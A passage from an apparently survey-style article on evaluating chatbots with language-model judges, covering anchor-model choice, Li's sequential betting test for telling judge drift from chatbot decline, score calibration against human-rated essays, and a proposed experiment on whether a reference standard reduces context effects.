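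Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing an anchor model from the middle of the set and checking it on a small sample first. In their test, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative candidates. But the middle moves as systems improve, so the anchor model has to be replaced from time to time, and win rates against the old and new anchors are not directly comparable.

### Regrading the same items to detect drift

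A company that runs a chatbot may have a judge score the chatbot's answers every day. If the average score falls, the chatbot may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter because its provider updated the model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes the two by having the judge regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The answers and their human scores never change, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

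These answers resemble the tone that Ward replayed unannounced, which revealed the drift in listeners' numbers. They are not standards in the usual sense, because the judge does not see them while it grades anything else.

Li's test works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge has not changed. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and each regrade multiplies it by:

1 + λ(q − g)

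Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled so that 0.5 means agreement and lower values mean a harsher judge. The average gap at the start is q, and λ is the stake, which depends only on earlier regrades. If the judge has not changed, g averages q, so the multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake. The bet is then fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. For answers scored on five criteria, Li runs ten bets, one on a harsher judge and one on a more lenient judge for each criterion, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

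Suppose q is 0.5, the judge becomes harsher by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the stake is 1. Without random variation, g is now 0.425, so each regrade multiplies the capital by 1.075. The capital passes 100 after 64 regrades. If the judge regrades one item for every five new answers, that takes 320 new answers.

A second set of bets tests whether the scores of the new answers have fallen. In the main version, Li blames the judge if the regraded items raise an alarm before the new answers do, or within 300 answers after the new answers' alarm. If only the new answers raise an alarm in that time, Li blames the chatbot.

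Li tried this on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with a change after the first 300 and 60 runs for each condition. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised most scores by at most 0.07. With 200 fixed items and a regrade for every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers after it happened. With 50 fixed items and a regrade for every twenty answers, it detected the change in only 4 runs. On a second dataset, of summaries, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the first settings.

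A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered most scores and could make a chatbot look worse when it hadn't changed. The method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs and the chatbot in the other 10. But in half of these runs the chatbot had also got worse, and Li counts "judge" as the right verdict there because a changed judge can't be trusted to assess the chatbot. A company that gets this verdict still has to recalibrate the judge and check the chatbot again.

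Li's method raised a false alarm in 3% of the streams in which nothing had changed. The common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every regrade, did so in 75%.

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested a simpler check for essay scoring. The old and new versions of a judge score the same essays, and a t-test compares the results. With twenty essays, the check detected four of five version changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, which shifted scores by only 19 points in 1,000, needed about 100 essays.

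The same study used human-scored essays to correct judges as well as to monitor them. Subtracting a judge's average error on 100 such essays reduced the typical error on new essays from 191 to 160 points. Also stretching or compressing the scale reduced it only to 154. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about individual essays, which no correction of the whole scale can remove. For one harsh judge, correction reduced the share of essays that wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

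This kind of correction happens after the judge has finished scoring, as when Fagot and Pokorny removed the bias that a standard had introduced into people's exponents. The judge never sees the human scores, so they cannot pull its own scores toward them.

Both methods need care if the judge grades in batches. Li's argument assumes that the chatbot cannot affect the fixed items' scores. But if a fixed item shares a prompt with new answers and the chatbot gets worse, contrast with those answers could raise the item's score. The method would then indicate that the judge had become more lenient, when only the chatbot had changed. Regrading the fixed items in fresh contexts avoids this, but it would miss a new version of the judge that differs mainly in how strongly neighbouring answers affect its scores.

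### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies measured whether a standard reduces a context effect. A test of this would need a judge to grade the same target items after good items and after poor ones, both with and without a standard in the prompt. The invented mean scores below are for the same target essays on a ten-point scale.

| | After poor essays | After good essays | Context effect |
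|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 6.8 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Standard in the prompt | 6.3 | 5.9 | 0.4 |

The last column shows the two context effects, and the difference between them (0.8) is the benefit of the standard. A uniform shift in scores would not affect this result. If the standard lowered every score in the second row by one point, that row's context effect would still be 0.4.

The threshold-priming experiments varied the neighbouring items, as did Xie and Alanwar. Lail and Markham, and Li, Dou and their colleagues, added standards to prompts that contained only one item to grade. A search of recent preprints found no study that both varied the neighbouring items and added a standard.

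The experiment would need to check the spread of the scores. As with the personality prompts, a smaller context effect could mean only that the scores had moved closer together, as the models' marks did in the physics study. Suppose that good and poor target essays differ by 3 points without a standard and by 1 point with one. Context effects of 1.2 without the standard and 0.4 with it would each be 40% of the corresponding difference. The standard would then have compressed the scale without making the judge less sensitive to context. The targets should therefore vary in quality and have reliable human scores.

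A standard also adds text to the prompt, and extra text might dilute the influence of the neighbours even without a score. A third version of the prompt could test this by including the same reference essay without its score. Repeating the experiment with a weak, a middling and a strong reference essay would show whether the judge's scores move towards the reference essay's score, as they did for some of the judges that saw reference answers scored 1 to 4.

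Editing the judge's earlier scores, as Xie and Alanwar did, would also be worthwhile. When DeCarlo and Cross's listeners gave numbers to tones, a fixed reference reduced the carry-over of errors but hardly changed the direct effect of the previous tone. If language models behave the same way, a fixed standard would weaken the influence of a judge's earlier scores but barely change the influence of the neighbouring texts. The comparison with people would not be exact, because a reference essay stays in the prompt while a tone fades from memory.

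Testing whether a fixed standard reduces a context effect would take a larger study than detecting the effect. The test compares the effect with and without the standard, which doubles the variance of the estimate if the two errors are independent. If the standard halves the effect, the difference to detect is also half the size of the original effect, so an experimenter would need about eight times as many target items to detect it as reliably as an earlier study detected the effect itself. Fewer would be enough if the same items react similarly with and without the standard.
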